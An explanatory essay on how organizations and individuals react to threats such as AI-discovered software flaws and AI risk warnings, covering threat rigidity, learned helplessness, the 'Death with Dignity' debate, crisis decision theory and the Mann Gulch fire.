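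Newspaper managers committed little to the internet when they saw it only as an interesting opportunity, but invested seriously once they believed it could take away their readers and advertisers. According to *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, a summary of later research from the business school ESCP, Gilbert considered seeing a threat both necessary and sufficient for overcoming resource rigidity, the failure to move resources.

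But the threat also made the newspapers' routines more rigid. Senior managers made more of the decisions, staff experimented less, and the newspapers concentrated on what they already had. They spent more money on websites that largely reproduced the printed paper.

A bank could make the same mistake with AI. Suppose its directors read about flaws that AI has found in common software. They triple the security budget and hire 20 engineers, but the bank still installs updates once a month, after a committee has approved them. It has overcome resource rigidity but not routine rigidity. The new engineers can find more flaws, but the bank takes just as long to install the fixes.

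Someone who studied this bank's budget would conclude that threat leads to change, while someone who studied its committee would conclude that it leads to rigidity. Differences in what researchers study probably explain part of the conflict between their findings. Researchers who count investments, acquisitions or new factories are measuring whether resources moved, whereas Staw and colleagues were mostly concerned with how people take in information and make decisions, which is closer to routines.

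Gilbert had argued that managers won't fund a response unless they see a threat, but that seeing one leads them to fund the wrong response. In *Change in the Presence of Residual Fit* (2006), he followed a single newspaper organization over time to see whether it could avoid this problem. He found that one part of the organization could see digital publishing as a threat while another saw it as an opportunity, provided that they were in separate units. Managers who feared losing the business could keep funding the online venture, while the people running it could experiment with it as an opportunity. The drawback was that the senior team had to manage units that acted on opposite views of the same development.

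The evidence is detailed but narrow. All eight newspapers were in one industry and faced the same technology, so the results may reflect something particular to newspapers, such as how much of their income came from advertising. Even if eight newspapers picked at random all behaved the same way, the true share in the industry could be as low as about 69%, and Gilbert neither picked his at random nor tried to estimate a share. Interviews and observed meetings can show how a sense of threat led to a particular decision, which a survey of 500 firms would do badly. The study is therefore good evidence that threat can release money and make routines more rigid at the same time, but weak evidence of how often it does.

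### Testing the newspaper findings on booksellers and phone companies

König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl (2021), in *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change*, repeated Gilbert's study with German book retailers and European mobile telecommunications companies, using extensive records that followed the companies over time. König's part of the work goes back to a 2009 dissertation, *Cognitive framing and incumbent inertia in response to technological discontinuities*, on how German booksellers responded to online shopping. The telecommunications cases probably came from Schöberl's dissertation on how four established mobile operators responded to "no-frills" competitors.

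Gilbert's account did not fit all of these companies. König and colleagues concluded that it was wrong to treat threat and opportunity as opposite ends of one scale. They used two scales instead, one for whether managers expected a loss or a gain and one for how much control managers thought they had.

When managers expected an imminent loss, their companies moved resources only if the managers thought they had a moderate amount of control. This is probably because managers who think they have very little control, or a great deal of it, see no reason to spend. For example, if the managers of a bookshop chain see online sales growing but think nothing they do will make a difference, they will see a website as a waste of money. If they are sure that customers will always prefer a shop, they will see no hurry to build a website. They have a reason to invest if they think the chain could lose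 but could still compete.

Companies also moved resources when managers expected a gain, at least if the managers considered the change particularly relevant to their business and felt strongly that they could control it. So a sense of threat was neither necessary nor sufficient for a company to invest.

König and colleagues also found that expecting a loss while feeling little control could harden routines, because it kept resources where they were. Without money, staff or time, nobody could develop a new way of working, so both resources and routines stayed rigid. In the newspapers Gilbert studied, by contrast, money arrived but the staff spent it in the old way.

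They agreed with Gilbert that separate units help, but gave a somewhat different reason. People in a separate unit develop their own identity, which makes them feel that they have something to gain and can control it. ESCP adds that the resulting sense of freedom encourages them to experiment.

FORRT's online atlas of replications lists only this replication of Gilbert's paper, *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia*, and records its outcome as mixed. That seems right, because the replication supported the distinction between resources and routines and the benefit of separate units, but not the claim that threat reliably frees resources.

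König and colleagues developed the revised theory from the same companies whose behaviour it explains, so it still needs to be tested on others. Four mobile operators are too few to cover all six combinations of its two kinds of expectation and three levels of control, although one company may pass through several over the years. It is also hard to say where moderate control begins, so someone who knows that a company invested may be inclined to describe its managers as having felt moderately in control. Researchers could guard against this by having one group rate the managers' statements and a separate group record what the company did.

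ESCP concludes that managers should talk about a disruptive change in terms of loss or gain to get resources moving, and should also manage how much control people feel. The first recommendation goes beyond the evidence. König and colleagues studied how managers saw the changes facing their companies and what the companies then did, but they did not test whether a leader can produce a useful perception by choosing different words.

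### Loss, gain and control together

Losing control may at first spur people to act, though other evidence suggests that they hold back. Greenaway, Storrs and colleagues (2015), in *Loss of control stimulates approach motivation*, found that depriving people of control energized them and made them more motivated to achieve their goals. They argued that this reaction helps people restore control and makes them feel better. The result is about individuals, and a motivated employee may still need several approvals before acting. Whether the motivation lasts may depend on whether people regain any control.

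Expecting a loss does not always narrow people's sources of information either. *Threat, Opportunity, and Network Interaction*, a study of workplace relationships, examined loss and control separately. It found that people tended to interact with more of their contacts when they faced a loss than when they faced a gain, especially if they were low-ranking. This fits the idea that losses make people search. The difference in rank matters for threat rigidity because senior people make most of the decisions under threat, and they seem to widen their contacts less.

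The table below uses these findings to predict how an organization will respond, depending on whether it expects a loss or a gain and whether its managers think they have low or high control over the outcome. George and colleagues also made four predictions, but theirs depended on whether an organization stood to lose or gain resources or control.

The prediction for losses with little control has the most evidence, since the work on threat rigidity, the test by Chattopadhyay and colleagues and the replication all support it. The prediction for gains with little control has the least, because it is mostly an inference from the finding that companies invested in a gain when their managers felt in control. High control in the table means managers think they can influence the outcome but are not so confident that they see no need to act.

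An organization facing AI may not fit into a single cell. A software company's sales department may see a gain it can control, while its security team sees a loss it cannot control. The company's response may then depend on which group the chief executive listens to.

| | Managers think they have little control | Managers think they have a good deal of control |
|---|---|---|
| **They expect a loss** | The organization keeps its money and staff where they are and repeats familiar routines. It may do nothing at all. | The organization moves money and staff to the problem and takes bigger risks, but may use the new resources in the old way. If managers feel completely in control, they may not move resources. |
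| **They expect a gain** | The organization waits, or invests a little and copies what others in its field do. | The organization invests if managers consider the change important to the business, and is more likely to experiment with new ways of working. |

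## When do people in organizations stop trying?

People who expect a loss they cannot control may cling to their routines, or they may stop trying. Threat rigidity theory mostly concerns clinging to routines. The main explanation of why people stop trying is learned helplessness, in which people who have repeatedly suffered harm they could not control become passive even about harm they could control. For example, a salesperson who has lost six customers because head office raised prices may not call a seventh who only wants faster delivery.

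Prolonged pressure may by itself make people in organizations stop trying, unless they learn that their actions make a difference. This idea comes from a 2016 explanation by two psychologists who had concluded that their earlier theory was wrong. Psychologists first saw this kind of passivity in laboratory dogs, and for decades they thought the dogs had learned that effort was useless.

### The experiments on dogs

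Baratta, Seligman and Maier recount in *From helplessness to controllability* (2023) how two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania discovered by accident that dogs given electric shocks they could not avoid later failed to escape shocks they could easily have escaped. To test whether the shocks had simply injured or exhausted the dogs, Steven Maier and Martin Seligman, two other students in the same laboratory, designed an experiment, which they describe in *Learned Helplessness* (1976).

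The researchers used three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in the first group could end each shock by pressing a panel with their nose. Each dog in the second group received the same shocks as a partner in the first, but pressing the panel had no effect. The third group received no shocks. A day later, they put every dog in a box where it could escape shocks by jumping over a barrier. The first and third groups soon learned to jump, but six of the eight dogs in the second group never escaped.

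The first two groups received identical shocks and differed only in whether they had control, so pain cannot explain why they behaved differently. The helpless dogs were also able to jump. Some crossed the barrier between shocks, and some bounded across when the experimenter opened a door at the end.

Maier and Seligman defined an animal as having control over an outcome if the outcome is more or less likely when the animal does something than when it does not. Suppose that 50% of break-ins fail when a security team investigates alerts, and 20% fail when it does nothing. The team has control, but it would have none if 20% failed either way. A team that raises the share of failed break-ins from 1% to 5% also has control, but 95% still succeed, so the team may easily conclude that its work is pointless.

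About two thirds of the roughly 150 dogs that received inescapable shocks between 1965 and 1969 became helpless, compared with about 5% of dogs that had received none. The other third behaved normally, perhaps because of their experiences before the laboratory. Dogs that first learned to end shocks themselves did not become helpless when they later received inescapable ones, an effect researchers call immunization.

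### How people explain their failures

Hiroto and Seligman tested 96 students for *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man* (1975). Some students tried to stop a loud tone with a button that did nothing. Others worked on puzzles with no solution, while the experimenter called their answers right or wrong on a fixed schedule. All the students then faced either a tone they could stop or anagrams they could solve. Those who had faced the impossible tasks generally did worse than those who had not, even when the second task was a different kind of task. The impossible puzzles had no clear effect on the anagrams until the researchers repeated that experiment with four puzzles instead of three.

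Each group had only eight students. Hiroto and Seligman also didn't know whether the effect lasted outside the laboratory, because the students saw both tasks as part of one experiment. The students who had faced impossible tasks reported trying as hard as everyone else. They may have misjudged their effort, but Maier and Seligman's explanation was that uncontrollable events also make it harder to notice when an action works. A team could therefore stay busy and still fail to see that one of its methods had started to succeed.

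The theory did not explain why one person stays helpless for an hour at a single task and another for months at almost everything. Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale revised it in *Learned Helplessness in Humans* (1978). They argued that when people find that nothing they do works, they ask themselves why, and their answer determines how long the helplessness lasts and how far it spreads. For example, a student who does badly in a mathematics exam may blame a lack of intelligence, a cause that is lasting, general and internal to her. She will then probably expect to fail next year and in other subjects, and think less of herself. If she blames a blurred copy of the exam, she has no reason for any of this.

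Blaming a lasting cause prolongs helplessness, and blaming a general cause spreads it to other tasks. Abramson and colleagues thought that blaming oneself lowers self-esteem but is not necessary for passivity. *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure*, published two years earlier, seems to contradict this. In its experiment, depressed students performed much better after they blamed their failure on hard problems instead of their own incompetence, and the researchers concluded that failure causes helplessness only if it reduces people's belief in their competence. But the difficulty of the problems is also a narrower cause than incompetence, so the students may have improved because they stopped expecting to fail at everything.

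Abramson and colleagues also distinguished people who think others could succeed where they cannot from people who think nobody could. The first group lacks self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry out a response, and the second lacks response efficacy, the belief that the response would work. The psychologist Albert Bandura, whom they quote, pointed out that these two problems need different remedies. Training helps people who doubt their skills but does little for skilled people whose organization ignores their work, because they need the organization to change.

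### Passivity as the default

Maier and Seligman wrote in *Learned helplessness at fifty* (2016) that their original theory, that animals learn to be passive, "got it backward". Passivity is the normal response to prolonged harm, and animals overcome it by learning that they have control.

The dog experiment fits both explanations. The dogs with a working panel later behaved like the dogs that had received no shocks, so the researchers assumed that nothing important had happened to them and that the other shocked dogs had learned something harmful. But the shocks may have pushed both shocked groups towards passivity, and the dogs with a working panel may have learned something that cancelled the effect.

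Researchers needed evidence from the brain to decide between the two. In rats, prolonged shock strongly activates brainstem cells that release serotonin, which inhibits escape and increases fear. When a rat detects that its own action ends the shock, part of its prefrontal cortex quiets those cells. Baratta and colleagues describe experiments in which some rats could end shocks by turning a wheel. When researchers switched off this part of the cortex, the rats turned the wheel just as well but later behaved as if they had never had control. When researchers activated the same part in rats that could not end the shocks, those rats later escaped normally.

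The new explanation also accounts for why helplessness in the animals usually wore off after two or three days, which would be odd if they had learned a general lesson about the world. The serotonin cells stay oversensitive for only about that long. The protection gained from having control lasts much longer, and rats that learned to end shocks in adolescence were still protected 56 days later. In other experiments, control also protected rats against a different harm, defeat by another rat.

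However, control did not protect female rats, though they turned the wheel as well as males did. They seemed to learn it as a habit, without tracking whether turning the wheel stopped the shock. When the researchers blocked one type of dopamine receptor in the prefrontal cortex, the females did learn that connection and were protected. So control may protect an animal only if it learns that its own action works.

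This changes the remedies. The old theory implies that only people who have come to believe effort is useless need help, and that the help should undo that belief. On the new theory, people under long pressure may become passive simply because nothing shows them that their actions matter. Baratta and colleagues recommend building a sense of control in unpleasant circumstances, because activating the rats' prefrontal cortex without shocks did not protect them. They also favour teaching people to analyse what works over drilling them in fixed habits.

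This suggests that telling staff they are capable would help less than an exercise in which they stop a simulated attack and see which of their actions stopped it. That extrapolates from rats to people in organizations, and Baratta and colleagues call even the step from rats to therapy speculative.

### How organizations teach people to give up

Martinko and Gardner applied the original theory to workplaces in *Learned Helplessness* (1982). They proposed that organizations often unintentionally condition employees to fail, and that employees stay passive after success becomes possible. Researchers call this organizationally induced helplessness.

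Ordinary rules and rewards can teach people to stop trying. If a company pays the same bonus whatever people achieve, employees learn that effort does not affect pay. If every proposal needs the approval of a department that always refuses, they learn not to propose anything. In a hypothetical software company, a tester reports serious defects before six releases, and the managers release the product anyway each time. A new director then gives testers the power to stop a release. The tester keeps filing short reports but never uses that power. Someone who arrived after the change might think she was lazy or did not care.

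The theory is plausible, but few studies have tested it in workplaces. Campbell and Martinko compared empowered employees with helpless ones in *An Integrative Attributional Perspective of Empowerment and Learned Helplessness* (1998). Interviews, questionnaires and observation all showed reliable differences in how the two groups explained events, what they expected, how they felt and what they did. This is good evidence that helpless employees exist and that an observer can recognize them, but it does not show that their employers made them helpless, because they may have expected to fail before they were hired.

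Other work is weaker. *Personal control in organizations*, a dissertation, gave people uncontrollable tasks to see whether they would set lower goals and seek less feedback. The results fit some predictions of helplessness theory but not its hypotheses about how individuals would react. *Learned Helplessness as a Predictor of Employee Outcomes* suggests that many incentive plans fail because helpless employees cannot see a link between effort and performance, but it leaves its propositions for others to test. Nobody seems to have run an experiment comparing two teams that suffer the same failures when only one can influence what happens.

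Without such an experiment, an observer should look for three things before calling a team helpless:

- The team went through repeated failures that it could not have prevented. Failures it caused through careless work do not count.
- It is passive now although action would work. The best sign is a similar team that is succeeding with the same staff and tools.
- It starts acting again once it sees that its own actions change the result. If it recovers after a holiday or a pay rise, something else was probably wrong.

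The last sign appears only after someone has tried the remedy, so until then a diagnosis of helplessness is a guess. A manager can test it with little effort by giving the team a small problem it can solve and making sure the team sees the result.

### Burnout, fatalism and sound judgment

Burnout is exhaustion from prolonged stress at work. A burned-out security analyst may be sure that her work stops attacks and still be too tired to do it well. She needs rest and fewer alerts. A helpless colleague could come back from a month's leave and still see no reason to open an alert. The same person can be both burned out and helpless.

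Fatalism is the belief that nothing anyone does will change the outcome. People can get this belief from a book or a friend without having failed at anything. They may still keep working, out of duty or because they enjoy the work.

Helplessness is harder to separate from a correct judgment that nothing will help. Abramson and colleagues gave the example of a father who tries everything to save a child with leukaemia, concludes that the disease is incurable and gives up. They counted him as helpless because, in their theory, it does not matter whether the belief is true. That makes sense for a theory of how expectations affect behaviour, but a manager should not treat a correct conclusion as a symptom. A team should therefore count as helpless only if some action would have worked.

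A judgment that nothing can be done can also go out of date. Doctors can now cure most children with leukaemia, so a father who gave up for the same reason today would be making a terrible mistake. People who make this judgment should be able to explain why and say what would change their minds. They will often put their effort somewhere else. A security team has not given up if it stops looking for flaws by hand, because AI finds them faster, and spends the time installing fixes.

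### "Death with Dignity"

AI safety researchers have argued about this distinction in their own field. On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced in a post that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". The announcement was partly an April Fool's joke, but the argument was serious. Yudkowsky thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity because nobody had, or was on course to find, a workable plan for alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

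Yudkowsky proposed that people keep working on the problem and measure their work by how much "dignity" it gained, which he defined as an increase in the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction, and each doubling of the odds adds one unit. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% therefore adds as much dignity as raising it from 50% to 67%. The first increase hardly changes anyone's prospects, and Yudkowsky joked that doubling the chances would only take them "from 0% to 0%". But it still adds a full unit, so people have something to gain even when survival looks out of reach.

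In the terms of helplessness research, Yudkowsky replaced an outcome people felt they could not affect with one they could. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains the post similarly. It says that people who care about survival but see no decent chance of it often give up, for example by lying in bed depressed or spending a high salary on pleasures, instead of doing whatever has the best chance of working.

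Yudkowsky rejected the idea that dignity meant giving up, since that would not improve the odds. He was just as worried about the opposite mistake of assuming that a favourite plan will work because everyone is doomed otherwise. He argued that people who reason this way make one comfortable assumption after another until they are planning for an imaginary world, and may talk themselves into reckless or unethical schemes. He also wrote that he had partly burned himself out and was now trying a little less hard.

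Critics thought Yudkowsky's post would make people passive whatever he intended. Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, agreed with Yudkowsky's strategy but found the name depressing. An online search for "dying with dignity" brought up terminally ill patients ending their lives, which suggests accepting death rather than fighting it. Ladish preferred "play to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A losing player looks for the few cards, or "outs", that could still win the game, and plays as if one of them will come.

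Ladish also mentioned a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered because Yudkowsky kept saying that all plans would fail. Ladish did not know how common this was, and one unnamed researcher is weak evidence, but the 1978 theory would predict it because the message gives a cause of failure that is both lasting and general. Some readers of Yudkowsky's original post called it a form of surrender, while one wrote that it had persuaded them to start working on alignment, since they could no longer count on the experts to solve it.

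Several commenters on Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* objected that a card player knows what is in the deck, whereas nobody knows all the ways AI might turn out well. They also warned that someone who believes they have found the only remaining chance might do something dangerous, and that it is easier to think of a plan that does great damage than one that solves the problem. Ladish agreed that this risk was real but thought the bigger problem was that too few people were trying to make good plans. The two sides largely agreed about strategy but disagreed about whether paralysis or overreaction was the greater danger.

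Neither phrase gives people direct experience of control. Nobody can watch humanity's odds of survival change, so researchers have to estimate how much dignity a project gained and may never learn whether they were right. If the research on rats applies to people, believing that their work matters may protect them less than seeing that it does. Work with quicker results, such as persuading a legislator or getting an experiment to run, may therefore keep pessimists going better than either phrase, though nobody has tested this.

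MIRI's later decisions are the best available evidence of what pessimists did next. In 2023 Yudkowsky argued publicly for international limits on AI that governments would enforce, if necessary by military strikes on rogue data centres. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it expected to prioritize policy and communications over its research. Harlan reported in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* that the institute had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and now gave top priority to public communication and policy change. It still supported some technical research.

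MIRI's leaders lost faith in one approach and moved their effort to another, which looks more like acting on a judgment than helplessness. There are slight signs of a slower period in between. Yudkowsky had said that he was working less hard, and MIRI published no newsletter between July 2022 and April 2024, although that gap could have many causes.

But MIRI is a poor place to look for people who became passive because of pessimism. Its leaders had chosen to work on the problem for years and had jobs that depended on continuing. A student who read the post and chose another career, or a researcher who moved to ordinary software work, would not have published a strategy update. Counting such people would have required surveying readers before and after the post about how much time they spent on alignment.

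## Why do decision makers freeze or rush in a crisis?

In a crisis, people can freeze within an afternoon or seize the first option they see, even if they have never failed before. Learned helplessness, by contrast, takes repeated failures to develop. Whether people freeze or rush seems to depend on what they believe about the danger, the alternatives and the time they have.

### Which AI warnings are crises?

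Political scientist Charles Hermann's *International Crisis as a Situational Variable* (1969) defines a crisis as a situation that threatens a group's most important goals, leaves it little time to respond and takes it by surprise. Whether a situation meets this definition depends on how the decision makers see it. Time is short, in Hermann's sense, when events will soon change the decision they face. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, American leaders believed they had to act before the Soviet missiles were ready to fire. President Kennedy ordered a blockade about a week after they first met to discuss the missiles.

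The October alarm over PHP was a crisis in this sense for many website operators. A break-in could have exposed their customers' data, attackers might soon have had a working exploit, and some of the flaws had gone unnoticed for more than a decade.

Warnings that people may lose control over AI usually fail to meet at least one condition of Hermann's definition of a crisis. The definition requires a threat to the goals of whoever has to decide, and a hospital's managers may not see even this enormous threat as a threat to the hospital. Nobody can name the date after which action would be too late, so waiting another month always seems possible. The warnings are also unsurprising, since researchers have repeated them for years. An actual accident could still surprise a company. Hermann suggested judging potential surprise by how often similar events have happened and whether a plan exists,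 and a company can lack a plan for something experts have long predicted.

Hermann combined the three conditions into eight types of situation. The table shows the four with high threat. The AI examples are interpretations, because Hermann was writing about foreign policy.

| Time and surprise | Hermann's name | How he expected people to decide | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little time, unexpected | Crisis | A few top officials decide with little new information. | The PHP flaws, for an operator who could not update at once |
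| Little time, expected | Reflexive | Officials carry out an existing plan with few changes. | The next such flaw, at a company that wrote a plan after October |
| More time, unexpected | Innovative | Officials search widely, and people with new ideas get a hearing. | A company's tests reveal an unforeseen danger months before a release |
| More time, expected | Deliberative | Many groups bargain over rival proposals. | Warnings that people may lose control over AI |

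The Berlin blockade of 1948 was a reflexive situation. General Clay, who led the American response on the ground, proposed an airlift in early April, and when the Soviets began to stop traffic to the city on 24 June, he called for it to start the next day. The first Soviet atomic test and the Communist victory in China in 1949, by contrast, led to a long debate in Washington over rearmament, which ended only when North Korea attacked the South in June 1950. If warnings about AI follow the same course as the events of 1949, they will lead to bargaining rather than panic, and a disaster may end the debate.

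Managers may also see a warning as unexpected but neither serious nor urgent. Hermann expected inertia in such cases, because offices pass the matter around, none regards it as its own job, and the discussion ends without a decision. Some of what looks like paralysis over AI may be inertia rather than fear, since often no department is responsible for a new kind of danger.

Charles Hermann hypothesized that crisis decisions tend to be extreme, either too strong or too weak, because a few people decide with little information and rely on rough analogies with earlier cases. Decades later, in *Transboundary Crises Through the Eyes of Policymakers*, Margaret Hermann and Bruce Dayton (2009) examined 81 crises that crossed borders and found that how urgent and surprising policymakers perceived a crisis to be helped shape how they made decisions. This supports Charles Hermann's choice of conditions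 more than his prediction about extremes, though by then he had dropped surprise as a necessary condition.

### Four questions on the way to a decision

Two managers can face the same crisis and respond differently. Irving Janis, who proposed groupthink, and Leon Mann offered an explanation in 1977 that psychologists call conflict theory. The conflict is the one a person feels on seeing serious risks in every option. Janis and Mann described four questions that people face after a warning, whether or not they ask them deliberately:

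1. Is it risky to carry on as before? People who think not carry on, which amounts to complacency.
2. Is it risky to change? People who think not switch to the most obvious alternative without examining it.
3. Is there hope of finding something better? People who have none avoid the decision. They put it off, pass it to someone else or think up reasons to ignore the warning. Janis and Mann called this defensive avoidance.
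4. Is there time to find it? People who think not search frantically and take whatever promises quick relief. Janis and Mann called this hypervigilance.

People who answer yes to all four questions search carefully for alternatives, weigh the drawbacks and risks of each, and reconsider before they commit.

Suppose a hotel group takes bookings through a supplier's software. On Monday morning the supplier writes that an AI tool has found a flaw that could let outsiders read guests' card details. The supplier knows of no attacks and will have a fix on Thursday. Closing online bookings would cost the group $36,000 a day.

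The group's operations director answers yes to all four questions. She thinks a leak would be disastrous and closing would be expensive, but she expects to find an option in between and gives herself until noon. She rings the supplier and learns that the flaw affects only the part of the software that stores card numbers. The hotels can take payment at reception without that part, so she checks that the receptionists can cope and turns it off.

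If only her first answer changes, she thinks it is safe to carry on. The supplier's last three warnings were false alarms, so she files the email, and the software keeps storing card numbers.

If only the second changes, she sees no risk in switching. A rival supplier has been offering a free trial and promises to move everything across by evening. She accepts without asking whether the rival's software has the same flaw, which it does because both firms built on the same free component.

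If only the third changes, she thinks carrying on and closing are both dreadful and that she has no other option. The supplier's helpline has told her to wait until Thursday. She puts the flaw on the agenda for Friday's meeting and forwards the email to the legal department. By the afternoon she is telling colleagues that criminals prefer to target banks.

If only the fourth changes, she still expects a better option exists but thinks she has no time to look for it. A news site has reported that attackers will have a working exploit within the hour, so she tells staff to shut down every computer that runs the supplier's software. One of those computers programs the room keys, and by six o'clock forty guests are waiting in the lobby because they can't get into their rooms.

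The flaw is the same in all these versions, and only her beliefs differ. The pattern alone does not show whether she decided badly, because her beliefs may be right. If the warning is trivial, filing the email is sensible.

In the last version, her mistake was to shut down far more than she needed to without asking what else depended on it. She could have acted just as quickly by closing only online bookings. Closing them for an hour would have cost about $1,500, far less than a leak of card details, and would have given her time to think.

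Careful search requires hope as well as fear. *Coping with serious threat*, a study of attitudes to the nuclear arms race, explains that Janis and Mann thought people confront a hard decision only if they believe a good one is possible. This hope is close to response efficacy, the belief that a response would work. In learned helplessness, people also lose that belief, but only after repeated harm, while the hotel director lost it after one call to a helpline.

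Complacency and the unexamined switch involve little stress. A career-advice handout from the University of Calgary describes both people who stay in an unsuitable occupation and people who keep changing occupations as fairly relaxed. Threat rigidity does not fit neatly here, because threatened organizations keep their old course when they are worried about it, unlike Janis and Mann's complacent people. A frightened manager could still fall back on the old routine because she persuades herself that it is enough, or because she grabs the first option that comes to mind.

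The theory implies that people search most carefully under moderate stress. Tait (1986), in *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress*, tested this with questionnaires from executives at 263 medium-sized manufacturers and found very limited support. Of four measures of careful search, only the number of alternatives considered had the predicted relationship with stress, and that relationship was weak. But every company had opened or expanded a plant in the past five years or was planning to, so the sample left out any that had frozen, and expanding a plant is rarely a crisis.

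Other researchers have measured these patterns as personal styles. *Assessing key soft skills in organizational contexts* describes the Melbourne Decision-making Questionnaire, which has 22 items on careful search, hypervigilance, buck-passing and procrastination. The questionnaire may help identify people who habitually put things off, but how someone usually decides is a poor guide to how a whole company will respond to bad news from a supplier.

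### Choosing before seeing every option

In 1987 the psychologist Giora Keinan tested whether stress makes people choose before they have looked at all their options. Keinan gave 101 students multiple-choice analogy problems on a computer and tracked how they went through the answers. Some students were under a threat of electric shock, and the stress was controllable for only part of this group. The other students faced no threat, and nobody had a time limit.

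The threatened students were more likely to answer before considering every option, and they went through the options less systematically. Whether they could control the stress made no difference. How students considered the options was related to whether they answered correctly.

A student completing the analogy "author is to book as composer is to" may choose "piano" before reaching "symphony". If the right answer is equally likely to be any of six options, someone who stops after four has a one in three chance of not having seen it.

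Keinan's students had all the time they wanted, so stress can cause haste even without a deadline. The hotel director might have rushed even without the news report. Keinan's result on control seems to conflict with the helplessness research, in which control protected the dogs. But Maier and Seligman tested the dogs a day after the shocks, whereas Keinan tested the students while the threat lasted.

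Tohill and Holyoak (2000) objected that threatening people with a shock while they solve problems changes the task, because waiting for the shock may distract them, however anxiety affects their reasoning. *The impact of semantic distance and induced stress on analogical reasoning* describes an experiment that avoided this by putting the stress before the problems. Some participants counted backwards from 1,000 in steps of 13 while the experimenters told them to go faster, and others counted up from 0. The first group then judged analogies less accurately, mainly because they accepted more false ones. The researchers measured wrong answers rather than skipped options, so this is only indirect support for Keinan. The objection also matters less for organizations, because a security chief under attack has to make decisions while expecting further attacks.

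Stress may also make people fall back on practised responses, though this step in the threat-rigidity model has the least direct evidence. *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures*, a paper on firefighters, reviews laboratory research in which stress hormones shifted people from pursuing a goal to acting out of habit. Firefighters are allowed to depart from standard procedures when conditions are unprecedented and lives are at risk. Because these situations are very stressful, crews may follow the rules most closely when they are supposed to use judgment.

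Keinan's students had time for a full comparison and did not use it, but a quick, disorderly search is sometimes the better method. In a later experiment with a more realistic task, people who used this "hypervigilant" strategy did better than those who searched carefully. The researchers argued that many real situations leave no time for a full comparison.

Laboratory stress is also much milder than a crisis. Yates, Klatzky and Young (1995), in *Cognitive Performance Under Stress*, pointed out that researchers cannot ethically threaten people with serious harm and must tell them beforehand what may happen. Experiments are also short, and because participants are warned, they reveal almost nothing about surprise, one of Hermann's three conditions. A student who may lose a 50-cent bonus can treat the choice as a puzzle, unlike a parent choosing a treatment for a dangerously ill child. Yates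 and colleagues thought it impossible to say whether the laboratory results hold under extreme stress.

### The Mann Gulch fire

Experimenters cannot create the danger and surprise of a disaster. *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (Weick, 1993) analyses a forest fire that killed 13 men at Mann Gulch, Montana, on 5 August 1949. It relies on Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire*.

Fifteen smokejumpers, who parachute in to fight remote fires, landed that afternoon and met a ranger already there. Their radio broke on landing. They expected a "10:00 fire", meaning one they would surround by ten the next morning, and they ate supper before setting out. The foreman, Wagner Dodge, sent them across the gulch under his deputy while he and the ranger ate. Soon after he rejoined them at 5:40, Dodge saw that the fire had jumped the gulch and was 200 yards ahead. He turned the men up a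 steep slope of tall grass. The 30-foot flames behind them were moving at about 7 miles an hour and gaining.

Dodge shouted at the men to drop their tools. Then he lit a fire in front of them and told them to lie down in the patch it had burned, where the main fire would have no fuel. Nobody did, though two men escaped through a crack in the ridge. Dodge survived in the ashes. The official inquiry concluded that the others would have lived if they had joined him.

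Weick argued that the men lost their shared understanding of what was happening just as they lost the organization that might have restored it. They had taken reassurance from small signs, such as one man taking photographs, and supposed that the fire could not be serious. While the deputy led the line, nobody was at the back to repeat orders and check that people understood them. After Dodge told them to drop their tools, they no longer had a reason to think of themselves as a fire crew. When he lit the escape fire, they saw a man they barely knew setting fire to their way out.

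In Weick's account, the crew stopped functioning as a group before its members panicked. He noted that the two who escaped through the ridge had stayed together, and that Dodge still thought of the men as his crew.

In Janis and Mann's terms, the men went from complacency to hypervigilance. But they did not need time to search for a better option, because their foreman had found one and was pointing at it. They failed to recognize it as a solution. Similarly, a security team could refuse an order to switch off its own AI defences during an attack if nobody had explained why that might be necessary.

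Mann Gulch shows that a trained crew can reject an option that would have saved it, so telling people the answer is not always enough. But a single case cannot show how often this happens, or that the loss of roles caused it. The men could hardly see or hear, and their training did not yet cover escape fires. Given what they knew, running was a reasonable choice, and it saved two of them. Those two may have survived because they stayed together, or because they were fast and happened to find the crack.

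Weick's theory concerns what the men thought, but the evidence is better on what they did. Maclean began collecting documents 27 years after the fire, when Dodge was long dead. In 1978 he took the two other survivors back to the gulch. Their memories were less accurate for the minutes before they reached safety than for what came after. Weick still judged the evidence strong, because Maclean had also used official records, objects left at the site and mathematical models of how the fire spread.

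In *Error and Blame, part 1* (2015), a blogger worried that organization theorists and managers had come to rely on Weick's analysis without knowing whether it was right. Parrish, Clark and Holloway (2020), in *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill*, applied the analysis to a 2013 Arizona fire that killed 19 firefighters. Studying another disaster does little to test it, because researchers would also have to study crews that fell apart but survived and crews that held together but died.

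Yates and colleagues recommended archives of minor incidents as a cheaper and larger source, such as the one where people in American aviation anonymously report anything that seems hazardous. They also acknowledged that investigators who expect to find the effects of stress may see them where none exist.

### Overreacting and underreacting on purpose

A response that looks like panic or avoidance may be deliberate. In *Understanding policy over- and underreactions in times of crisis*, the political scientist Moshe Maor argues that governments sometimes choose disproportionate policies after careful debate, and that such policies can succeed.

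One of his examples is the promise by Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. In a financial panic, investors sell because they expect others to sell. An unlimited promise can stop them, but they might test one with a carefully calculated limit. Another example is the American bank rescue of 2008. Congress approved $700 billion for it within a month of the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, then cut the sum to $475 billion once the banks had stabilized.

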